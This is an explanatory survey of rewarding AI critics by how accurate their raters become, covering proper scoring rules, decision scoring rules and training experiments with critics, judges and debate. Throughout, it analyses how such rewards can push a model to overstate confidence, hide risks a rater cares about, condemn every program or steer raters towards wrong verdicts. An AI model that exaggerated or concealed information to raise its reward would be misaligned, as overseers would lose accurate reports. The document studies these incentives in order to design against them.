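Averaging also doesn't remove mistakes the raters share. If seven independent raters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 71% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 29% of the time. Copies of one model are far from independent. Carro and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy from using seven model judges instead of three. Discussion among seven judges raised accuracy from 58% to 64% when the panel included different models, but not when all seven were copies of the same model.

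A plain average may not be enough even when the judges are different models. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a model on scores from several judges and found that the simple average did no better than the best single judge. Giving more weight to confident judges, and ignoring outputs on which the judges disagreed strongly, did better than any single judge. They had to rely on confidence and agreement because their tasks had no simple check. A developer who has labels can instead measure which judges are accurate.

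A critic can also be right for the wrong reason, and collecting more verdicts won't reveal this. Yang and colleagues note that random guessing gets a yes-or-no judgement right half the time, so critiques with faulty reasoning often earn the full reward. They added a second reward based on whether the model could use the critique to produce a correct solution, and the critics improved.

### What the rater is trying to do

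A verdict depends on both what the rater believes and what the rater wants. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) gives the example of a study in which people decide whether to book a flight. Participants who book gain $0.50 if the flight is punctual and lose $1 if it is delayed. Those who decline lose $0.50 if it is punctual and gain $0.80 if it is delayed. Under these payments, it makes sense to book only if the chance of delay is below about 36%. Someone who declines when the chance is 40% has decided well, but a researcher who scored the decision as a prediction of delay would mark it wrong 60% of the time.

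Suppose two raters read a critique of a program and both conclude that the program has a 40% chance of being faulty. One wants to be right as often as possible, so she passes it. The other thinks that missing a bug is much worse than a false alarm, so he fails it. The critique earns a point only from the rater whose verdict is correct, even though it led both to the same estimate.

Raters also need to know roughly how common faults are. Suppose a warning is four times as likely to appear when a program is faulty as when it is fine. If half the programs are faulty, a rater who reads the warning should put the chance of a fault at 80%. If one in ten is faulty, the chance is only 31%, and the rater should usually still pass the program. A developer who trains on equal numbers of faulty and correct programs therefore has to tell the raters, or their verdicts will depend on a guess about how many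 programs are faulty.

Hullman and colleagues say that an experiment must specify the possible states of the world, the available choices, how the information relates to the truth, and how choices are scored. A perfectly rational participant should be able to work out the best response from what the researchers provide. They examined 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, and only 10 met this standard in any condition. In 25 of the 39, the researchers evaluated decisions by a different rule from the one they used to pay participants. Flat payments are a common cause. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies and found that 88 described the parts of their payment scheme, but only 47 of those mentioned both base pay and a bonus.

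Even when an experiment doesn't meet this standard, Hullman and colleagues accept that if researchers assign help at random and accuracy rises, the help caused the rise. A reward requires only this kind of comparison between critiques, so training can proceed with imperfect instructions. But the assistant then learns what helps the raters it was trained with, who may be on flat pay and want to finish quickly. It may be less helpful to a reviewer who is responsible for the code.

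When the judge is a model, its prompt sets its goal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests how much this matters. The original prompt included instructions to demand a concrete failing input before calling a program wrong and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. Removing these and similar instructions raised the judge's macro-F1 from 0.66 to 0.75 when it saw only the answers, and left it at 0.85 when it also saw a critic's opening assessment. The apparent gain from the critic therefore fell from 19 points to 10, although the critic had not changed.

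Low uplift can mean that the help contained little information or that the rater didn't use it. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) distinguishes these cases by calculating how much a rational decision maker would gain from the same information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information similarly and notes that people may gain less than this value by giving a model's advice too much or too little weight.

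Asking for probabilities removes some of the ambiguity about goals. If researchers pay raters by a proper scoring rule, they can use a rater's stated probability that a program is faulty to work out afterwards what the rater should have decided, however missed faults are weighed against false alarms. A "pass" or "fail" alone doesn't give them enough information to do this.

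## When does paying an adviser by results make honest advice pay best?

Economists and computer scientists studied how to pay advisers long before anyone trained an AI critic. In their usual setting, a client knows less than the adviser and can't check the advice directly, but can announce a payment rule in advance. The theory assumes that the adviser has beliefs and says whatever earns the most on average, which is a reasonable first model of an assistant trained by reinforcement learning.

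### Forecasts that change nothing

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is p, and tells her client that it is r. The next day the client pays her 1 minus the squared error, a version of the Brier score. If it rains, her error is 1 − r, and if it stays dry, it is r. Her average pay is:

1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on what she reports, and it costs her nothing when r = p. The rule is therefore proper, meaning that honesty pays at least as well as any other report. It is also strictly proper, because every other report earns less. A flat fee of $5 is proper too, as Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, but it gives the forecaster no reason to be accurate.

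Some payment rules look sensible but are not proper. Suppose a forecaster reports r as the chance of rain, and the client pays r if it rains and 1 − r if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% earns 0.58 on average by reporting 70%, and 0.70 by reporting 100%.

Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, restate a theorem that describes every proper rule, apart from a technical condition on infinite scores. For an event with outcome x, equal to 1 if it happens and 0 if not, the payment must have the form:

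S(r, x) = G(r) + G′(r)(x − r)

Here G is a convex function, meaning that its curve never bends downwards, and G′ is its slope. If the forecaster believes the probability is p and reports r, her average pay is G(r) + G′(r)(p − r), which is the height at p of the straight line that touches the curve at r. Such a line never rises above a convex curve, so she can't earn more than G(p) on average, and she earns that by reporting p. For the squared-error payment, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p).

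*Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that every decision problem has an equivalent proper scoring rule. The client makes the best decision for the belief the adviser reports, then pays the adviser whatever that decision turns out to be worth. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) includes the converse, that every proper rule comes from some decision problem. So if a rater passes a program whenever it is probably correct, giving the adviser one point for a right verdict is a proper rule. It isn't strictly proper, because reported beliefs of 55% and 99% lead to the same verdict and the same pay.

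### When the forecast decides what happens

All of this assumes that the forecast doesn't affect what the client later observes, but advice usually does. If a television channel asks which of two shows would draw more viewers in a single slot, it will learn only the audience of the show it broadcasts. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analysed this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), for a client who takes the action with the highest forecast chance of success.

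Suppose a client asks an adviser to recommend one of two repairs to a program and to forecast the chance that it will work. The client always follows the recommendation and pays 1 minus the squared error of the forecast. The adviser believes that repair A has a 70% chance of working and repair B a 5% chance. With honest forecasts, the average payments are:

Repair A: 1 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.79

Repair B: 1 − 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.95

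The adviser therefore recommends the repair that will almost certainly fail. A client who saw the 5% forecast would probably object. But if the client asks for both forecasts and picks the higher one, the adviser can report 5% for B and 4% for A, and nobody will test the figure for A.

An honest adviser earns more on average when a repair's outcome is more predictable, whether the repair is likely to work or to fail. The adviser earns least on a repair with a 50% chance of working, and earns more on any repair with a chance below 30% than on A. Changing to another proper score doesn't help. Under the logarithmic score, the adviser earns an average of −0.61 on A and −0.20 on B.

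### Paying for the result

To fix this, the client has to pay for good results as well as good forecasts. Let u be the utility the client actually gets from the recommended action, meaning its value to the client, and let v be the adviser's estimate of that utility beforehand. The client pays:

g(v) + g′(v)(u − v)

where g is convex and increasing. Suppose the adviser believes that the action is worth m on average. The average payment is then g(v) + g′(v)(m − v), the height at m of the line that touches g at v. As before, the adviser can't do better than g(m) and gets it by reporting v = m. So for any given action, an honest estimate pays best. It remains to choose the action, and because g is increasing, g(m) is largest for the action with the highest expected utility.

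If g(v) = v², for example, the payment is 2vu − v². Counting a working repair as 1 and a failed one as 0, the adviser earns 0.49 on average for recommending A and 0.0025 for recommending B. Othman and Sandholm found this rule for two outcomes, and Chen and Kash extend it to any number. The rule works only if no action has negative expected utility, because v² rises as v falls below zero, which would reward an adviser for recommending a very harmful action.

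The squared-error payment failed because its curve, 1 − p(1 − p), falls as p goes from 0 to 50%. Adding a bonus of one point whenever the repair works changes the curve to 1 + p², which rises over the whole range. Repair A then earns 1.49 and repair B about 1.00.

The simplest choice is g(v) = v. The payment is then v + (u − v) = u, so the adviser receives exactly what the client gets. With g(v) = 0.1v, the adviser would receive a tenth of that. The estimate v cancels out, so the payment rewards the adviser for recommending the best action but not for estimating its value honestly.

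Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), in *Decision Scoring Rules*, prove that essentially no other kind of payment works. Their setting is more general, because the client may see some private evidence e before acting. The expert recommends an action for each possible e and reports two lists of numbers. The first, Q, gives the probability of each e. The second, μ, gives for each e its probability multiplied by the expected utility of the recommended action in that case. Let b stand for the two lists as the expert believes them, and r for the lists the expert reports. The theorem states that a decision scoring rule is proper if and only if the expert's average score has the form:

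F(r) + f(r) · (b − r)

Here F must be a convex function with f as its subgradient, and no component of f that multiplies an entry of μ may be negative. A subgradient is the slope of a line or plane that touches the curve without rising above it, so it can exist even where the curve has a corner. If the component for a particular e is positive, the expert does strictly worse by recommending a poor action in that case. Without private evidence, Q drops out, μ is the expected utility, and the theorem gives the payment above with F = g. For the rule to be proper, g therefore only has to be non-decreasing, but where g is flat, the expert has no incentive to recommend the better action. The proof uses a general result from *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) and sets aside some degenerate cases.

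Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that a proper rule can't strictly reward honesty about any other feature of the outcome, such as how variable it is. Suppose two actions are worth the same on average but one is more predictable, and the client pays more for recommending the predictable one. If the other action became very slightly better on average, the adviser would still recommend the predictable one, and the client would end up with the worse action.

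The payment can be seen as a sale of shares in the client's project. Under the rule 2vu − v², an adviser who reports v buys 2v shares, each paying u, for a total price of v². Each extra share costs more than the one before, so the adviser keeps buying until the next share costs more than they think it is worth. The number they buy therefore reveals how much they think the project is worth. Since that number can't be negative, the adviser cannot bet against the project.

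With several experts, the same restriction applies to each of them if their private information could support any conclusion, so none may profit when the project fails. Debate violates this restriction because the debater with the wrong answer earns a reward when the judge makes a mistake. Debate could still work, because the theorem covers experts who know things the others can't rule out, whereas two copies of one model know mostly the same things and can expose each other's errors.

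### Asking about every option

A client may want a forecast for every action, perhaps to understand why one is better. Chen and Kash show that if the client always takes the action that looks best, no payment rule can make honesty strictly best for the adviser. The adviser could slightly change the forecast for a rejected action without changing the decision, and the client would never see that action's outcome to check the forecast against it.

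Their solution is for the client to choose partly at random, so that every action has some chance of being taken. The client scores the forecast for the chosen action and divides the score by the probability of choosing it. Suppose the client takes the more promising repair 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. The adviser's average pay with honest forecasts is:

0.95 × (0.79 / 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.9525 / 0.05) = 0.79 + 0.9525

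The probabilities cancel, so the adviser earns the same as if the client had tried both repairs and scored both forecasts. The adviser no longer benefits from steering the client towards B.

But this honesty comes with worse decisions. The chosen repair works about 67% of the time, compared with 70% if the client always took A. Payments also vary widely, averaging about 0.83 when the client takes A and about 19 when the client takes B. Reducing the random choices to 1% would improve the decisions but raise the average payment for B to about 95. Chen and colleagues add that the client's promise may not be credible, because someone who has just learned that an action is bad has a strong reason not to take it. If the client needs only one good recommendation, paying the adviser a share of the result avoids the problem.

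Random choice matters even more when several experts update a shared forecast and each is paid according to how much she improves its score. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever the final forecasts show is more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts are 67% for solar and 40% for wind. The last expert agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a 33% chance. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also falsely claims that wind, the option she believes is better, has no chance, the company chooses solar and she earns 2/9 on average.

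### Advisers with a stake in the decision

So far the adviser has cared only about the payment. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers an adviser who also cares which decision the client makes. In the paper's example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster about the chance of rain before choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor's decision doesn't affect the weather, so the mayor can check the forecast whichever venue is chosen.

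Suppose the mayor books the hall if the forecaster reports a chance of rain above 40%, and the forecaster then gets a kickback worth 0.1 on the scale of the squared-error payment. If he believes the chance is 30%, reporting just over 40% costs him about 0.01 in expected payment and earns him the 0.1 kickback. He would gain by exaggerating in this way for any belief between about 8% and 40%. Keeping the threshold secret would reduce the temptation but not remove it.

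Boutilier subtracts the adviser's private benefit from his pay. If the mayor deducts 0.1 whenever she books the hall, the deduction cancels the kickback and the forecaster does best by being honest. Boutilier proves that every proper payment in this setting is an ordinary proper score minus the adviser's benefit from the decision taken. The score may have to be generous, because an adviser who expects the client to choose his favourite option anyway might otherwise prefer to say nothing.

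The client has to know how large the private benefit is. If she knows it only to within a range of width δ, and always deducts a fixed amount such as the midpoint, the adviser can gain at most δ by lying. Under the squared-error payment, a lie that moves the forecast by d lowers the adviser's expected payment by d², so the adviser has no reason to move it by more than √δ. If δ is 0.01, a lie can still move the forecast by up to 10 percentage points.

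An assistant might have a stake of this kind if it also earned a reward whenever the rater passed the answer, for example because the same model wrote the answer. A developer who set that reward knows its size and can subtract it. But if earlier training has left a model inclined to defend its own answers, the developer doesn't know how much to subtract.

### A share of the rater's success

In the simplest rater-accuracy reward, the rater is the client, the verdict is the action, and a correct verdict has a utility of 1. The assistant gets a point exactly when the rater is right, so its reward is a share of the rater's utility. If a critic thinks a program is 70% likely to be faulty, its expected reward is 0.7 if the rater fails the program and 0.3 if the rater passes it. The critic therefore does best by arguing for the verdict it believes, and it can increase its expected reward by finding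 out whether the program is faulty and showing the rater why.

An ordinary proper score would also be safe here if every item had a label, because the developer would know the truth whatever the verdict. But the problem with the two repairs returns if the assistant chooses what it is judged on. Suppose a critic reports one fault in a program, says how confident it is, and earns 1 minus the squared error. It earns 0.99 on average for a harmless fault it is 99% sure of, and 0.76 for a serious bug it is 60% sure of. Rewarding the critic with a share of the rater's success would favour the serious bug if the verdict depends on it.

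However, the one-point reward doesn't make the assistant honest about its confidence. Suppose 80% of raters fail the program when the critic says it is probably faulty, and 95% fail it when the critic says it is certainly faulty. A critic that is 70% sure the program is faulty gets an average reward of 0.62 points with the first statement and 0.68 with the second, so it gets a higher reward by exaggerating.

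Scoring the rater's stated probability removes this incentive. The rater's belief takes the place of the forecaster's report, so the assistant does best when the rater comes to share its belief. Under the Brier score, a critic that is 70% sure earns −0.21 on average if the rater becomes 70% sure, and −0.29 if the rater becomes 99% sure. The logarithmic score that Band and colleagues used gives the same kind of incentive. Neither score requires every sentence the assistant writes to be true, because the reward depends on the rater's final belief.

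The assistant's reward must also reflect the rater's priorities. Suppose a rater considers missed bugs so harmful that she fails any program with more than a 20% chance of being faulty. If the assistant believes the chance is 40% and says so, she fails the program and has a 40% chance of being right. If it claims the chance is only 10%, she passes the program and has a 60% chance of being right. A reward for correct verdicts therefore rewards the assistant for hiding a risk she cares about. The developer could avoid this by giving missed bugs more weight in the reward, to match the rater's priorities, or by basing the reward on the accuracy of the probability she states and leaving the decision to her.

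### What the argument assumes

The theory assumes that the adviser maximises average pay and ignores risk. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of how statisticians question experts, notes that matching a scoring rule to an expert's attitude to risk is hard in practice. The one-point reward is unusually safe from this problem because it has only two possible payments, and anyone who prefers more pay to less wants the better chance of the larger one. But under 2vu − v², a cautious adviser would understate v, because a low estimate narrows the gap between the payments for success and failure.

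It also assumes that the adviser already has the relevant information. Chen and colleagues explicitly leave out the effort of acquiring it. For a critic, the equivalent might be a penalty for length. If the extra words needed to explain a bug properly lose the critic 0.05 points, the critic gains from including them only if they raise the rater's chance of being right by more than five percentage points.

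Another assumption is that the rater follows the advice, because honest advice earns the most reward only when it makes the correct verdict more likely. If the rater ignores the advice, the assistant gets the same reward whatever it writes. If the rater distrusts the assistant so much that he does the opposite, the assistant would get more reward by arguing for the verdict it thinks is wrong.

The adviser must also affect the result only through the advice. A model that writes both the answer and the argument can break this condition by making a bad answer easy to reject. Influencing the rater by means other than information would also break it. Finally, the client must measure the result correctly, because if a wrong verdict is labelled correct, the adviser earns more by leading the rater to that verdict.

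Even when all these conditions hold, the theorems only describe which advice earns the most reward. They don't guarantee that training will produce that advice, or that a model will give equally good advice when it expects no reward.

### When reviewers check only accepted answers

Outside a labelled dataset, developers often learn the truth about only some answers. Suppose a company runs the programs its reviewers approve and deletes the ones they reject. Bugs in the approved programs eventually show up, but nobody finds out whether the deleted programs would have worked.

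An assistant that advises these reviewers can earn a point when they pass a program that works and nothing when they pass one that doesn't. The company still has to decide what the assistant earns when they fail a program, and its choice determines which advice pays best:

| Assistant's reward for a failed program | Programs it does best to recommend |
|---|---|
| Nothing | All of them |
| One point | None, unless it is certain they work |
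| Left out of the average | Only those it is surest about |
| Half a point | Those with more than a 50% chance of working |

If the assistant earns nothing when a program is rejected, it benefits from recommending even a program with a 5% chance of working. If it earns a full point for each rejection, the company is treating every rejection as correct, so the assistant can get a perfect score by condemning everything. If rejected programs are left out of the score, the assistant could reach 99% accuracy by recommending a few trivial programs and rejecting hundreds of good ones.

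Paying the assistant a fixed half point for each rejected program gives it the right incentive without any labels for those programs. With full labels, a program that has a chance p of working would earn the assistant p on average if the reviewers passed it and 1 − p if they rejected it, so passing would pay better whenever p was above 50%. The fixed half point sets the same threshold, because passing the program still earns p on average. If a faulty program would do serious damage, the company could raise the payment for rejections to 0.9, and the assistant would recommend only programs with more than a 90% chance of working.

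However, a fixed payment can't correct an assistant's mistaken beliefs. The critic that raised a false alarm about commonpath might believe that every program using that function is probably faulty. If the reviewers trust the critic, they delete all those programs and never discover the mistake. The critic keeps collecting half a point for each deleted program, and the company can't count the false alarms.

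The company can find these mistakes by checking some of the rejected programs at random. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant marking only one question on each exam. If the marker might choose any question, and divides the score by the chance of choosing that question, a student's expected mark is the same as if the marker had read everything. Students then have no reason to neglect the questions that markers rarely choose.

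The company would have to build a solar plant to learn whether it would have been profitable, but it can test a rejected program without releasing it. For programs, it can therefore choose at random which verdicts to check, without randomising its decisions.

Suppose reviewers reject 400 programs and the company tests 20 of them, chosen at random. Each tested program represents 20 rejected ones, so if 4 of them work, the company would estimate that the reviewers rejected 80 working programs, with a 95% interval of about 23 to 175. If it tested 100 programs and 20 worked, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to about 51 to 117. If the company relied on appeals instead, it would overestimate how common false alarms were, because programmers would mostly appeal when they were confident that their program worked.

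## What happened when models were trained on this reward?

Few experiments have trained a model by rewarding it for the accuracy of the person or model it helps. Training worked well when readers relied on the model's text for their information, but poorly when a critic had to convince a judge that could work on the problem independently.

### Paragraphs that help a reader forecast

Band and colleagues ran the fullest test, using the logarithm of the probability that a reader gave the true answer. They started from Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, and TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions with known answers. Training had three stages:

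1. For each of 10,000 questions, they sampled eight paragraphs from the model and had a stronger model, Claude 2, merge them into one. The merged paragraph stated how confident to be in each claim, based on how often it appeared. If seven of the eight paragraphs named the same band, for example, it might put the chance at about 90%. They then trained Llama to imitate the merged paragraphs.
2. Claude read the new model's paragraphs on another 20,000 questions, listed the possible answers and gave each a probability. Two small models learned to imitate Claude, one listing the answers and the other supplying the probabilities. Together they formed a cheap reader.
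3. Using 40,000 more questions, the model wrote paragraphs, the cheap reader made forecasts from them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raised the reward over 1,500 steps. A penalty discouraged the model from drifting far from its starting point.

The cheap reader judged each answer separately, so its probabilities didn't have to add up to 100%. A paragraph that led it to give 90% to each of three answers would have earned ln 0.9, or about −0.11, whichever was right. Band and colleagues therefore used this reward, leaving out a constant:

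R = ln q − 5 × |1 − T|

Here q is the probability of the true answer and T is the total over all the answers. In the example, T is 2.7, so the penalty is 8.5. They proved that the rule is strictly proper for any multiplier above 1. They also treated any q below 0.0001 as 0.0001, so the logarithm could not fall below about −9.2.

The main baseline used the same Llama model and the same questions, but its reward depended only on whether the paragraph gave the correct answer. The evaluation compared the models on the accuracy of the reader's top answer and on calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when forecasts are grouped by stated confidence. A model that is always certain and right 60% of the time has an error of 0.40.

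Each cell below gives accuracy, then calibration error:

| Test | Reward for correct answers | Imitation only | Imitation, then reader's forecast as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, simulated reader | 63.3%, 0.37 | 61.0%, 0.17 | 64.7%, 0.11 |
| Trivia, human readers | 59.6%, 0.40 | 57.4%, 0.16 | 60.1%, 0.12 |
| Science exam questions | 56.1%, 0.44 | 54.9%, 0.31 | 56.9%, 0.21 |
| Biomedical questions | 38.0%, 0.62 | 38.5%, 0.39 | 38.9%, 0.34 |
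| Biographies | 39.9%, 0.60 | 44.5%, 0.30 | 46.8%, 0.27 |

The final model was far better calibrated than the baseline, but most of the difference came from imitation. The baseline never expressed doubt, so Band and colleagues counted it as always certain. On trivia with the simulated reader, learning to state confidence by imitation cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.17, and training on the reward cut it further to 0.11. The reward also raised accuracy by nearly four points. With human readers, calibration improved by a similar amount, but accuracy rose only 2.7 points, which may be due to chance.

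The human readers were crowdworkers who had passed two rounds of tests. For each of 1,008 questions, they saw the correct answer and the models' paragraphs. They reported how much confidence each paragraph supported in its leading answer, and whether that answer was correct. They were told to take the text literally and ignore what they already knew. The test therefore shows that people and the simulated reader extract similar forecasts from the same paragraph. It doesn't show how much the paragraphs would help people who could use their own knowledge, so it doesn't measure uplift. Band and colleagues also removed five of the fifteen workers because their answers had stopped agreeing with Claude's, which may have made the match between people and the simulated reader look closer.

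The model had trained on trivia alone, and the last three rows show that its calibration carried over only partly to other tasks. On biomedical questions, confidence and accuracy still differed by 34 points on average. The biography test checked every factual claim in a paragraph about a person. Even the model trained only by imitation was more accurate than the baseline on this test. Band and colleagues attribute this to the model making vaguer claims, which were easier to get right.

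### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) used a verdict instead of a forecast. One model wrote ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions, and a second model, the listener, decided whether to accept each answer based on how confident it sounded. They hid the answer itself from the listener, leaving only the surrounding text, because the listener otherwise tended to rely on its own knowledge.

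They then ranked the answers to each question. Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected tied for first, followed by right answers that it rejected, then wrong answers that it accepted. They trained the first model on pairs of these answers using direct preference optimisation, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely without needing a separate reward model.

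Five people then judged answers from before and after training, and the researchers excluded questions whose answers the people already knew. The number of wrong answers they accepted fell from 32 to 17, while the number of right answers they accepted hardly changed, from 31 to 30. Counting rejections too, correct verdicts rose from 41 of 79 (52%) to 54 of 78 (69%). The sample is small, but this is close to a direct test of a rater-accuracy reward.

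The ranking did little to reward getting more answers right, because a wrong answer that the listener rejected counted as much as a right one that it accepted. The model was about as accurate as before on the questions it answered. It learned to hedge, and it declined to answer about a quarter of the questions in an automated test, up from less than 1%. It also learned to sound surer when it was right. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered correctly and gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its reason. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that people might find this manner annoying.

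A later method removes the reader altogether. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model gives an answer and a number for its confidence, and a proper scoring rule penalises errors in that number. Let u be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let v be the stated confidence. With the Brier score as the penalty, the reward is:

u − (v − u)² = 2vu − v²

The two sides are equal because u² = u when u is 0 or 1. This is the payment that Othman and Sandholm found for an adviser who recommends an action and estimates its value. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a corresponding result for language models, in which a model scores best under suitable scoring rules by giving its most probable answer and reporting its actual confidence in it. The method takes fewer resources than training with a reader, but it doesn't reward clear explanations, since nobody has to understand them.

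### Finding evidence for a fixed reader

Assistance can also be evidence that someone else wrote. In *s3*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to search Wikipedia over several rounds and select documents for a second, frozen model, which used them to answer a question. The reward was the frozen model's accuracy with the selected documents minus its accuracy with the top three results of a plain search, so it was a form of uplift.

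They needed only 2,400 training questions. The table gives the average accuracy on six sets of general questions with three different frozen readers:

| Frozen reader | Plain search | Trained searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.5% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 51.1% | 58.9% |

The similar gains suggest that the searcher had learned to find useful documents, not just to exploit one reader's quirks. The searcher also helped with medical questions, where accuracy was 65.3% without search, 65.1% with a plain search and 68.3% with the trained searcher.

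Jiang and colleagues trained the searcher only on questions that the reader had got wrong with the plain search, so it had no practice at preserving right answers. This would be risky for a critic that can invent faults. A searcher is less able to mislead, because it can choose a misleading passage but can't write one. The test sets included questions that the reader could already answer with the plain search, and average accuracy still rose, so any harm on those questions was smaller than the benefit on the others.

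### A critic that has to convince a judge

In the main experiments of Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the critic, Bob, was rewarded for arguing against Alice's maths solutions, but his reward levelled off early. To find out whether he could do better, the researchers froze Alice and trained Bob with ground-truth labels. Under B-judge, which rewarded Bob's own assessment, he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, including on problems outside the training set. Under B-convince, which rewarded him when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict, his reward rose only slowly.

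This is the most direct test of the rater-accuracy reward for a critic, but the evidence is limited. The researchers published one learning curve for each reward, warned that the two aren't directly comparable, and did not analyse the critiques in detail. They suggested that the judge may have been too noisy or too hard to sway, and left finding the cause to future work.

A noisy judge gives different verdicts on the same text. Suppose one critique leads it to the right verdict 60% of the time and a better critique 70% of the time. If the judge reads each critique eight times, as in the paper's main experiments, the worse critique will get the higher reward about 25% of the time, and the two will tie about 19% of the time. Bob could still learn, but he would need many comparisons. With 64 readings of each critique, the worse one would get the higher reward only about 10% of the time.

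If the judge keeps its first verdict whatever Bob writes, all his critiques of a solution earn the same reward, and he learns nothing from them, however often the judge reads them. The judge had some basis for its own verdict, since it could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by collecting several critiques of each solution and having the judge read each critique many times. If the judge is noisy, its verdicts will vary between readings of the same critique, but its average verdict will still differ between critiques. If critiques rarely change its verdict, the average will stay close to the verdict it gives without one. Including correct critiques written by experts would also help. If those changed the judge's verdict and Bob's did not, that would mean the judge can respond to the right arguments but Bob had not found them.

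The judge can't have been stubborn in every respect, because Bob could talk the judge out of accepting a solution. In early debate experiments without a word limit, he soon won on almost all problems by writing at length. In those debates he always argued that Alice was wrong. Under B-convince he also had to support her when she was right, which the researchers think made the task considerably harder. Separate results for right and wrong solutions would show whether Bob failed at only one of these two tasks.

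Bob may also not have known which side to take. The Bob trained to convince the judge came from a separate run from the Bob trained to classify solutions, and it learned about Alice's mistakes only through the judge's verdicts. Starting B-convince from the model trained under B-judge would test this. If progress were still slow, the difficulty would be persuading the judge.

### Rewarding the critic for a correct revision

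Researchers have had more success with a close variant that rewards the critic if another model, after reading the critique, revises the answer and gets it right. *RL4F* (2023) is an early example. It trains the critic by reinforcement learning and keeps the model that does the task fixed.

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to programming. The critic and the rewriter started as the same 32-billion-parameter model, and they trained only the critic. They first had the model write critiques using the results of running the program, then trained the critic to produce similar critiques without seeing those results. In a second stage, the critic earned one point whenever the revised program passed all its tests. The rewards were noisy because they depended on both the critique and how the rewriter used it. Training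 was unstable with an algorithm that predicted the value of each critique, so they used GRPO instead.

On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, the model solved 7.9% on its first attempt. After the first stage of training, one round of critique and revision raised this only to 8.4%, because the revisions fixed programs for 3.5% of the problems and broke them for 3.0%. After reinforcement learning, revisions fixed programs for 4.7% of the problems and broke them for 0.9%, which raised the share solved to 11.8%. About two-thirds of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from breaking fewer correct programs.

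The critic also raised the score of GPT-4o, a stronger model it had not trained with, from 20.6% to 23.0% on the same problems. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of newer problems, GPT-4o scored lower with the trained critic (33.4%) than with the untrained one (35.4%).

### How a rewriter differs from a rater

To reward revisions, the developer needs tests that can grade any program, because a rewriter produces a new one each time. If the task is a maths problem, a reference answer is enough. Rewarding a rater's verdicts requires only one label for each program, such as "incorrect" for program A.

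A rewriter also has to be able to act on the critique. A rater can reject a program given proof that it fails, but the critic gets no reward for that proof if the rewriter doesn't know how to fix the fault. *ReCrit* allows for this by giving only a small penalty when a wrong solution stays wrong, on the grounds that the failure reflects the limits of the model's ability.

False alarms can reduce the critic's reward less with a rewriter than with a rater. The false warning about commonpath earned nothing with a rater, but a rewriter who believed it might replace commonpath with another check that also works. The new program would pass its tests, and the warning would earn a full point.

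A critic is rewarded only if the rewriter's revision is correct, which removes much of the reward for persuading the rewriter of something false. But the critic could also earn the reward by writing a correct program for the rewriter to copy, which wouldn't necessarily show a rater what was wrong with the original.

The results of Xie and colleagues suggest that training a critic to prompt good revisions does little to improve its verdicts. Their critic ended each critique by judging whether the program was correct. The macro-F1 of these judgements rose from 61.2 to 68.6 in the first stage, when the critic learned from critiques based on test results. Training with the reward for revisions then raised it only to 69.1.

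In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with maths questions. They tried three rewards: one for a correct revision, one for the change in correctness, and one that gave 1 point for correcting a wrong answer but only 0.2 for keeping a right one. The first two made the critic too cautious, so the rewriter kept right answers but corrected few wrong ones. It makes sense that they behaved alike, because they differ only by the correctness of the original answer, which the critique can't change. The third made the critic too aggressive, and the rewriter spoiled more right answers. Under each reward, the critic got better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

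To solve this, Xi and colleagues trained the critic in two stages. The first stage rewarded it for judging the original answer correctly, much as B-judge rewarded Bob. The second stage rewarded it for correct revisions, kept part of the first reward, and penalized it for moving far from the first-stage model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they report gains of 9% on the kinds of task used in training and 6% on others.

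*ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic for a system that detects sarcasm in posts with images, combines both rewards in a single stage. The critic gives each answer a score s, and earns s − 1 if the answer is right and 1 − s if it is wrong. It earns a second reward if its feedback improves a frozen model's revision. The first reward, like the payment of r or 1 − r for a rain forecast, is not proper, so it encourages the critic to overstate its confidence.

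The two-stage method could also be tried on Bob. He would first learn to recognise Alice's mistakes under B-judge, then learn to convince the judge under B-convince while still earning some reward for his own assessment. This wouldn't make a stubborn judge easier to persuade, but Bob would at least start the second stage able to tell which verdict to argue for.

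## What have bug-finding critics shown?

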